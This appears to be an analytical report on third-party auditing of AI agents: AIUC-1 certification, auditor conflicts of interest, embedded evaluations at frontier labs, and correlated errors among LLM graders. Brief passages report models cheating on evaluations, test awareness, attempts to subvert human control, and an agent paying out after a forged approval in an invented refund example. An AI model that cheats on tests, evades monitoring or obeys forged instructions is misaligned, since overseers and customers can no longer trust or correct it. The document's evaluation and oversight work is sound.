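AIUC has good reason to test the deployed system, because a separate copy may have different data connections, permissions or limits. A pass on that copy could mislead the buyer about the real product. For this reason, AIUC argues in its filing that reviews should consider the agent in its deployment environment.

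Testing the refund agent in production, though, raises the containment problem again, unless the testers use special accounts or replace the payment tool. "In production" may just mean the production build running in a test account. Sigman's first step includes setting up a technical environment, but neither he nor AIUC's filing explains how that environment is isolated.

The July text of the standard also does not require vendors to freeze the agent during the tests, so the results may describe more than one build. Some vendors may well freeze the agent voluntarily or run every test in one day. The buyer can find out only by asking for the build number and the test dates.

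An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore evidence about a certified product, but not necessarily evidence from a pre-deployment audit. The tests still take place before the retailer buys the product, and the retailer can ask the vendor to repeat the payment tests on the exact configuration it intends to use.

### Who accredits the auditors

Audit firms' publicity makes it hard to see who has approved them to audit against AIUC-1. BSI advertises its AIUC-1 service beside a statement that the national bodies ANAB (United States), RvA (Netherlands) and UKAS (United Kingdom) have accredited it, but those accreditations are for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's announcement of its AIUC-1 role also mentions an ANAB accreditation, which is for ISO/IEC 42001 too.

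AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. In a November press release, Sensiba (2026) calls AIUC "the accrediting body". According to the release, Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer, then audited Cresta, a customer-service AI platform, while AIUC observed. AIUC granted full accreditation after this "witness audit". The security specialist Zeltser also concludes, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, that the scheme rests on AIUC's own authority and not on an external accreditation body.

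The auditors may still be competent under this arrangement. Watching a firm carry out a real audit is a sensible way to check its skill, and many of the firms hold outside accreditations for similar work. But those accreditations cover audits of management systems, and no outside body vouches for the AIUC-1 audits themselves. Sensiba mentions a new collaboration between AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, but doesn't give its terms.

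### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Vendors often present an AIUC-1 certificate along with two older credentials. Fieldguide, for example, holds all three. The three cover different things, but a buyer who sees them together may think that each confirms the others.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures that govern an organisation's use of AI. A certificate shows that the organisation has such a system. Sensiba, which audits against the standard, points out that a certificate doesn't show whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

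SOC 2 is an attestation in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, such as those that restrict access to customer data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. Neither deals specifically with prompt injection or unauthorised actions by agents.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
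|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A specific agent or product, with the controls around it | The organisation's AI management system | The organisation's general controls over its service |
| Result | Certificate and audit report | Certificate | Accounting firm's attestation report |
| Authority behind the assessors | AIUC | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB and UKAS | The AICPA's professional rules |
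| Outside tests of how the agent behaves | Yes, at least every three months | Not required | Not required |
| Use in the refund case | Shows that someone tested the agent's tool calls | Shows that the vendor has a process for managing AI risks | Shows how the vendor protects the retailer's data |

AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that directly addresses whether an agent might pay a refund it shouldn't. It is also the youngest and has the least outside oversight. Zeltser recommends checking whether a certified vendor also holds ISO/IEC 42001, since a well-tested agent may not stay safe for long at a firm that manages changes badly.

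### Who decides what the certificate covers

Zeltser's main criticism of AIUC-1's scope is that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which agent to submit, and which tools, data flows and settings the audit covers. A vendor with two refund agents could certify the one that only drafts replies and display the badge on a page that advertises both. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be suspicious of a scope that refers only to "the agent".

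AIUC's published guidance covers part of this. Its scoping methodology uses an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context to determine which requirements apply. Its filing also lists what an assessment should include: models, prompts, retrieval sources, memory, tools, permissions, sub-agents, approval points and spending limits. An auditor who followed this list would produce a scope much like the refund agent's manifest. The filing also proposes a definition of "AI agent", but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary rather than for the standard.

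The vendor still chooses which product to submit. According to Fin, AIUC notes that certificates typically cover specific products, not the whole company. The buyer therefore has to compare the certified scope with the contract, tool by tool. If the vendor added a store-credit tool after certifying its refund agent, the certificate applies to an earlier version that had fewer ways to lose money.

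Zeltser also warns that documentation alone can satisfy the requirements in the safety and society areas. His warning fits the July text on society, which lets vendors "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. It fits less well on safety, where three requirements call for outside tests every quarter. The retailer can reasonably give those test results more weight than the accompanying policies.

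Promotional statements about certificates often claim more than the scheme does. In Fieldguide's press release, an AIUC co-founder says that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy for enterprises". In a filing submitted less than three months later, AIUC said that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use of the product is properly configured and controlled. The filing is the better guide for a buyer, because the retailer will connect the refund agent to its own orders, staff and payment system, and the certifier may have tested none of them.

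### Two reports on the refund agent

Suppose the vendor offers the retailer a certificate from a broad, invented scheme, with this summary:

> The vendor's AI refund agent meets the standard for security, safety and reliability. Assessors tested it with thousands of adversarial scenarios, and the vendor has fixed the issues they found. Independent auditors reviewed the vendor's policies and controls, including those for data protection and incident response. Technical tests take place every quarter. This certificate is valid until September 30, 2027.

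A second auditor, also invented, has written a narrower report:

> Build 4.2.1 of the refund agent, as described in the attached manifest, made no improper payment in 300 attempts by simulated dishonest customers, each with a different scenario. In 1,000 ordinary requests, it made one wrong payment, of $15, and escalated 6% of the requests. Both payment results meet the thresholds set before testing. The agent had all four of its tools, but the payment tool was a mock. A language model played the dishonest customers, adapted to the agent's replies and could send up to ten emails per attempt. The previous build, 4.2.0, failed because it paid $450 after a forged staff approval in three of 300 attempts. The vendor changed the payment tool so that it checks the approval record itself, and we tested build 4.2.1 with new cases. People read every flagged trace and 100 others, and found no shortcuts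 or signs of test awareness. The vendor refused our request for a version without the email filter. We did not test for leaks of personal data, emails in other languages or the retailer's real payment system.

The certificate looks more reassuring at first because it covers more subjects, mentions thousands of tests and reports no failures. The narrow report contains a failed build, a refused request and a list of omissions.

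But the certificate's wording would fit two very different agents, and both vendors could truthfully say that they had "remediated the issues". One agent might have resisted all 500 attacks on its payment tool, which would put its failure rate on such attacks below about 0.6% if the attacks were independent. The other might have made improper payments in five of only 20 such attacks, and its vendor might then have rewritten the prompt without anyone testing the new version.

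The retailer can use the narrow report to estimate how often the agent will fail. Zero failures in 300 independent attempts put the failure rate below about 1% for the kinds of attack tested. One failure in 1,000 ordinary requests gives an observed rate of 0.1% and an upper bound of about 0.5%, so at 10,000 ordinary requests a month, the retailer should expect about ten wrong payments and plan for as many as 50. The retailer can also compare the manifest with the product on offer.

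The report is more useful because it includes the failed build. The retailer learns that a forged approval once worked, how much it cost and how the vendor fixed it. The fix doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so the retailer can test it directly by sending the payment tool a $450 request without a recorded approval.

| The retailer's question | Broad certificate | Narrow report |
|---|---|---|
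| Is this the build I would buy? | Unknown | Yes, if the manifest matches |
| How often will it overpay dishonest customers? | Unknown | Below about 1% of attempts, for the attacks tested |
| Could an email that gets past the filter fool it? | Unknown | Unknown, because the vendor refused the test |
| Does it leak personal data? | Assessors probably tested this, with results unknown | Not tested |
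| Does the vendor have a plan for incidents? | Yes, according to the auditors | Not examined |
| Will anyone test it again? | Every quarter | Only if someone commissions it |

The certificate is still useful. A vendor whose agent never overpays could have no plan for a data breach, and the retailer would not learn this from the narrow report. The certificate would be more relevant than the report if the retailer mainly cared about the vendor's general competence, but it is much weaker evidence for deciding whether to let this agent spend money.

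The vendor can supply most of the missing information by releasing the report behind the certificate. The retailer should ask for the certified build and model snapshot, the number of scenarios that involved the payment tool, the failures before and after the fixes, and the results of the latest quarterly retest. If the vendor supplies them, the certificate may prove to rest on better evidence than the narrow report. If it refuses, the retailer can have the payment tests run on its own configuration before it signs, or start with a refund limit low enough that it could afford the losses from mistaken refunds.

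## Who appoints and pays the auditor

The narrow report on the refund agent lists a failed build and a refused request, but not who hired the auditor. The vendor probably did, since a firm that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays its own assessor. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, after the bond market, where a bond's issuer pays the agency that rates it. Under this arrangement, the retailer relies on the auditor's judgement but isn't the auditor's customer.

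### How payment can bias an honest audit

Auditors don't have to lie for the vendor's money to affect the result. Competent auditors disagree about borderline cases, and a vendor can look for one whose judgement suits it. Suppose an honest auditor would pass a borderline agent half the time. If the vendor hires three such auditors separately and shows customers only a pass, it will have at least one to show with a probability of

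$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 87.5\%$$

Repeat business gives the auditor a reason to keep the vendor happy. AIUC-1 certificates need renewing every year, so an audit firm that fails the refund agent may lose several years of fees. Audit firms compete for this work, and according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

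The auditor may also earn more from other work for the vendor than from the audit. If a firm earns $40,000 from auditing the vendor and $400,000 from advising it on security, a harsh finding puts both sums at risk. The firm may even audit safeguards it designed.

A vendor can keep an awkward subject out of the contract, as the refund agent's vendor did with leaks of personal data. An auditor who insists on testing for leaks may lose the job to one who doesn't. Developers can also limit an audit by allowing little time for it. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four days.

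Control over publication matters most when the results are bad. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but readers may need the same information to judge the risk.

### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC runs the AIUC-1 scheme from the standard to the certificate, and it also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. *What to Make of AIUC-1* reports criticism from Zack Korman, who argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. A stricter standard, for example, would probably mean fewer certificates and fewer insurance policies to sell.

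The vendor chooses the audit firm that reviews its documents, but AIUC tests the agent, so the vendor can't choose a lenient tester without leaving the scheme.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Credit rating agencies had no such incentive, since they did not have to cover investors' losses on bonds they had overrated. The strength of this reply depends on whose losses the insurance covers, how much it pays and who carries the risk.

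If the vendor holds the policy, the retailer may recover its money only when the vendor is legally responsible. Customers whose valid refund requests the agent refuses may have no insured loss. AIUC would then have a financial reason to test for overpayments but little reason to test for wrongful refusals.

Suppose the policy covers the part of a loss between $50,000 and $1 million (all figures in this example are invented). Ten wrongful refunds a month, at up to $200 each, cost at most $24,000 a year, so the insurer never pays for the failure the retailer sees most often. If a data leak costs $20 million, the insurer pays $950,000 and others bear the remaining $19.05 million. The insurer's incentive is strongest for losses between those extremes.

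AIUC could carry the insured risk itself or pass most of it to another insurer. Let $F$ be what AIUC earns by certifying a doubtful agent, $q$ the added chance of a claim, $C$ the size of the claim, and $s$ the share that AIUC pays. Certifying the agent is profitable if

$$F > q \times s \times C$$

If $F$ is $60,000, $q$ is 10% and $C$ is $950,000, AIUC expects to lose $95,000 in claims when it carries all the risk, so it does better to refuse the certificate. If it carries a tenth of the risk, it expects to lose $9,500 and does better to issue the certificate.

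An insurer that takes on the rest of the risk has a reason to check AIUC's work, and could raise its price or withdraw after heavy losses. It would need claims data to do this well, but a new market has little. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot yet assess catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted third party. If AIUC is both tester and insurer, its insurance business lacks that outside check.

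The retailer should therefore ask whether the vendor holds a policy, whom and what it covers, what its limits are, and how much of each claim AIUC pays. If AIUC pays a substantial share of the losses from wrongful refunds, its reply is strong in this case.

### Evidence from pollution audits, website seals and bond ratings

The strongest evidence on issuer-pays auditing comes from a two-year randomised trial of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the trial. The plants had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator.

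About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the others, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff returned to some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

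The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment contributed. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, because they gave auditors reason to expect that someone would catch a false reading.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman compared websites certified by TRUSTe, which sold a privacy seal, with other websites. He used independent ratings of whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A likely explanation is that dubious sites gained most from a seal, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. The study was observational, so other differences between the sites could have contributed, but the gap remained among complex commercial sites. Firms also paid for a seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American business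 organisation, but that seal did not show the same pattern, so payment alone doesn't make a seal worthless.

Bond ratings provide a historical comparison because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged only investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that between those years Moody's gave higher ratings on average to the same bonds. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings rose mainly for bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

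These studies are relevant to AI agents because the incentives are similar. The refund agent's vendor chooses the auditor, the retailer can't easily repeat the work, and a vendor with a weak product may gain most from a badge. It would also be suspicious if many certified agents only just met their pass thresholds, as the pollution readings did.

However, pollution readings follow a standard method and are compared with a legal limit, while an agent's failure rate depends on the attacks, the harness and the scoring. An auditor can make an agent look safer by choosing easier attacks, even while reporting every number truthfully. Anyone repeating the measurements would therefore have to check the choice of tests as well as the failure count. Agents are easier to check in one respect, because a second auditor can rerun a frozen version in the same sandbox, whereas a plant's emissions change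 from day to day.

The Gujarat trial also had hundreds of plants and a regulator that received the reports. There may be enough enterprise agents and audit firms to try something similar, but there are only a few frontier developers and qualified evaluators. Enterprise buyers can protect themselves by refusing to buy, which the plants' neighbours could not do.

### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

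Some researchers want governments to use private auditors more systematically. In 2023, Hadfield and Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, has proposed a similar scheme with licensed "independent verification organisations". Under this scheme, participation is voluntary, and developers that a verifier certifies receive some protection from legal liability. A verifier that fails to uphold the government's standards can lose its licence.

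The argument for private verifiers is largely that they would add capacity. According to Fortune's commentary, most experts in frontier AI safety work for the developers, and a paid profession could attract engineers, security researchers and auditors to work outside them. Private firms can often hire faster and pay more than a government agency, and they can update a test when agents change without waiting for new legislation. Competition could reward better methods, and an auditor with many customers has a reputation to protect. Freedman adds that separate verifiers could keep technical facts apart from political choices.

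In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl thinks competition would push verifiers the other way. Developers would favour a verifier that was fast, cheap and no stricter than the licence required. He compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for a package of loans could take its business to a more lenient agency. The rating agencies had government approval too, but any penalty came years later and never threatened their survival.

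Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) supports Scholl on this point. As Fitch gained market share, the ratings issued by the two established agencies rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

Scholl also doubts that reputation is a sufficient safeguard. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after failing as Enron's auditor, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. He cites a fine of only $745,000 for accountants who had worked for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He doesn't expect facts about AI to stay out of politics either, since vaccines are politically disputed despite the evidence that they are safe.

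Scholl thinks buyers are a weaker check than they seem. The owner of a new building wants a strict fire inspection because the owner would suffer in a fire, but some buyers of AI products might prefer a lenient verifier because they get the features while other people bear part of the risk. In the refund case, the retailer has a fairly good reason to want a strict audit, since it loses its own money when the agent overpays. It has less reason to worry about a flaw in the underlying model that might help someone attack another company.

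Hadfield and Clark partly answer this criticism by letting the private regulator impose penalties, a power that Scholl says Fathom's scheme lacks. A verifier that can only withdraw certification loses a customer each time it does so. But Clark also has a stake in the proposal, because he co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the firms choosing a verifier.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. A government might solve this by having some audits repeated and giving more assignments to verifiers whose findings the repeat audits confirmed. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy instead of for developers' approval. Scholl's criticism is strongest against schemes in which developers choose their verifiers freely and nobody repeats the audits.

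### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research had already tried this kind of embedded evaluation in a summer pilot.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably.

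| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
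| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The models' internals during training, to find and correct problems | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo has negotiated useful publication rights with OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement.

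The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but perhaps not that it concerned a monitoring failure.

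Employees may also hesitate to raise problems with an assessor. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, hearing both accounts may make other employees less willing to speak up.

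OpenAI also influences who does the work and what they can find. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company can often approve each member of an assessor's team. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though the company has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

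The assessors have less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

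A larger gap is that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi observes. An assessor might establish that a monitoring system works in tests without learning whether managers act on its alerts. This could matter a great deal, because in the Hugging Face case staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue.

The assessors also have different relationships with OpenAI. Part of Goodfire's work is helping to fix the models, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of a sale could still affect an assessor's judgement.

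Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on stress tests of training methods intended to prevent scheming. Its staff therefore know the subject well, but they may have to judge the effects of methods they helped to study. Apollo announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has also published its own norms on conflicts of interest.

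*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating serious concerns. OpenAI's pilots are a reasonable start, particularly given Apollo's right to disclose its limits, but they don't yet provide that kind of scrutiny.

### Anthropic, Accenture and the open letter

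Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to make the models misbehave and testing their safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, though the details were still unsettled when the partnership was announced.

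Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A report that damaged confidence in Claude could hurt Accenture's consulting business. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it would face much the same conflict if it evaluated OpenAI.

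More than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on September 18, the day Anthropic announced the arrangement. The letter asks that evaluators meet at least three conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs them.
- They have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- They accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. A fixed fee would satisfy the third, since the letter doesn't rule out all payment by developers. But Accenture can still expect to lose future work if Anthropic dislikes its findings, even if no contract makes that work depend on them.

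Large firms still have a practical advantage as auditors. Many assessor organisations are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that this makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. A consulting firm with many other customers can survive losing one evaluation contract and can supply more staff than a nonprofit. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic removes part of that advantage. Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by separating Faculty's pay and management from the consulting business, but NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the conflict.

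Control over publication is also unsettled. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, but two people told Reuters anonymously that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control as recently as October 5. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while a working relationship developed. That policy gives the company more control over new evaluators, whose independence readers have had less chance to judge.

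### METR's funding rules and government testers

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It did the Hugging Face investigation without a fee, according to its report, and assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic is also discussing embedded work that METR would fund itself. Refusing payment removes the most obvious financial pressure, since METR doesn't lose a fee when it criticises a developer.

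METR still depends on the developers for access. According to NPR, it has acknowledged that it has a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies" because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics of METR's independence and points to its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff.

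Developers have also had some control over METR's publications. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

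METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently, even though OpenAI had approval power over the report. This is good evidence that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but readers can't tell whether it left out others.

Taxpayers fund two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither needs a fee from the developers whose models it tests. However, both have relied largely on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and both answer to elected governments, which can change their priorities. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. These bodies are of little direct use for auditing the refund agent, because they concentrate on frontier models rather than vendors' products.

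### Remedies and their limits

No single remedy deals with all the ways a vendor or developer can influence its auditor. The table compares the main ones.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees and conflicts | Hidden business relationships | The conflict itself |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job or consulting contract with the client | Dependence on the audit fee |
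| Pooled fees | Fear of losing a particular customer's payment | Influence by whoever controls the pool |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | A narrow scope or poor access |
| Publication rights | Suppression of bad results | Evidence that the auditor never saw |
| Repeat tests by another auditor | Careless or biased work | Faults that both auditors miss |

Disclosure is the cheapest option and the easiest to introduce. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, which includes questions about conflicts of interest. The public knows that SecureBio had four business days with Astra because SecureBio disclosed it under this standard. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A buyer can use such a disclosure to discount a weak audit, but disclosure did not give SecureBio more time.

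Cooling-off periods stop an evaluator from moving straight into a job or contract with the firm it assessed. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include them, along with conflict disclosures. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it could make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

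With pooled fees, developers or vendors pay into a common fund and someone else hires the auditors. The fund needs independent managers, or its contributors could collectively keep the budget too small for difficult tests. Membership would also have to be hard to leave, because otherwise a developer that disliked an auditor's findings could withdraw.

Random assignment would suit enterprise certification better than frontier audits, because more firms can do the work. But it would achieve less under AIUC-1 than it did in Gujarat, because AIUC could assign audit firms at random and would still run the technical tests itself. Another laboratory would have to repeat some of those tests to give buyers a comparable check.

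Existing standards address some conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which treats client fees as a threat to a certifier's impartiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids certifiers from selling management-system consultancy and bars people who have advised a client from auditing that client for at least two years. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and the rules apply to the certification of management systems, not to AIUC's tests of individual agents.

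Legislation could oblige developers to accept terms that evaluators can't negotiate alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take laws that mandate outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The EU's Code of Practice requires independent assessments in specified situations, but signing it is voluntary. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help buyers identify a bad auditor but would not by itself stop vendors from choosing and paying a friendly one.

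The White House accord of September 29, 2026 relies on voluntary action. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Independence depends mostly on who funds the evaluators, how much access they have and whom they report to, but the recent pledges leave these terms open, as CNBC points out.

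The retailer could improve the refund audit without waiting for a law. It could name three qualified auditors and choose one at random, letting the vendor object only to a specific conflict of interest. The vendor would pay the whole fee into escrow before testing starts, so it couldn't withhold payment after a bad result. The auditor would accept no other work from the vendor for two years and would send the report to both parties on the same day. Trade secrets could go in a confidential appendix, with a public note of what it covers.

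The retailer could also pay for the audit, perhaps with other buyers. If ten retailers split the cost of a $50,000 audit equally, each would pay $5,000. Some might wait for the others to pay. A purchasing manager who has already decided on the product may also not want it to fail. But a group would have more influence over the scope than one retailer, and could insist on testing for leaks of personal data.

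## When the auditor relies on the vendor's models and records

The refund audit could be wrong even if ten retailers shared its cost, leaving the auditor with no financial reason to please the vendor. The auditor may grade traces with a language model that makes the same mistakes as the agent, or read logs that the vendor could have altered.

Frontier evaluators rely on vendors for both records and models. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR depended on OpenAI for the transcripts and used one of OpenAI's models to analyse them.

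### Graders that share the agent's mistakes

The refund agent might pay $450 because it treats a forged email thread as genuine. A grading model from the same family (models that one developer built in similar ways) may make the same mistake and mark the case as correct.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express this risk with a formula. Suppose the agent and the grader each miss a fault, such as the forged thread, with probability $p$. If their misses were independent, both would miss it with probability $p^2$. The correlation $\rho$ measures how far the true figure exceeds that, as a share of the variance $p(1-p)$:

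$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{both miss}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.10 and the tests contain 1,000 faults, so the agent misses about 100. With $\rho = 0$, the agent and the grader miss the same 1% of the faults, so the grader overlooks about 10 of the agent's 100 errors. With $\rho = 0.44$, they miss the same $0.01 + 0.44 \times 0.09$, or about 5%, and the grader overlooks about 50. With $\rho = 1$, the grader overlooks all 100 and adds nothing to the audit.

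Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. If $n$ graders have the same miss rate and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the share of them that miss a fault has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

For independent graders the variance would be $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The refund auditor applies the same correction to repeated runs of one scenario. With $\rho = 0.44$, nine graders count as $9/4.52$, or about two, independent votes. No number of graders could count as more than $1/0.44$, or about 2.3.

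Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the correlation of 0.44 by working backwards from a measured result of about two votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.440, equivalent to 1.99 votes.

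All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. An auditor should therefore not treat a unanimous pass from several grading models as close to proof.

### Choosing a grader from another family

Several studies have found that models favour answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older open-weight families judge pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for answer quality, including with human ratings.

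Removing the model's name from the traces would probably not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding which model wrote each medical answer removed only about 8% of the judges' bias toward their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families, but found no such bias in Llama and Mistral judges.

A grader from another family may still share many of the agent's mistakes. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 average for other pairs. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60.

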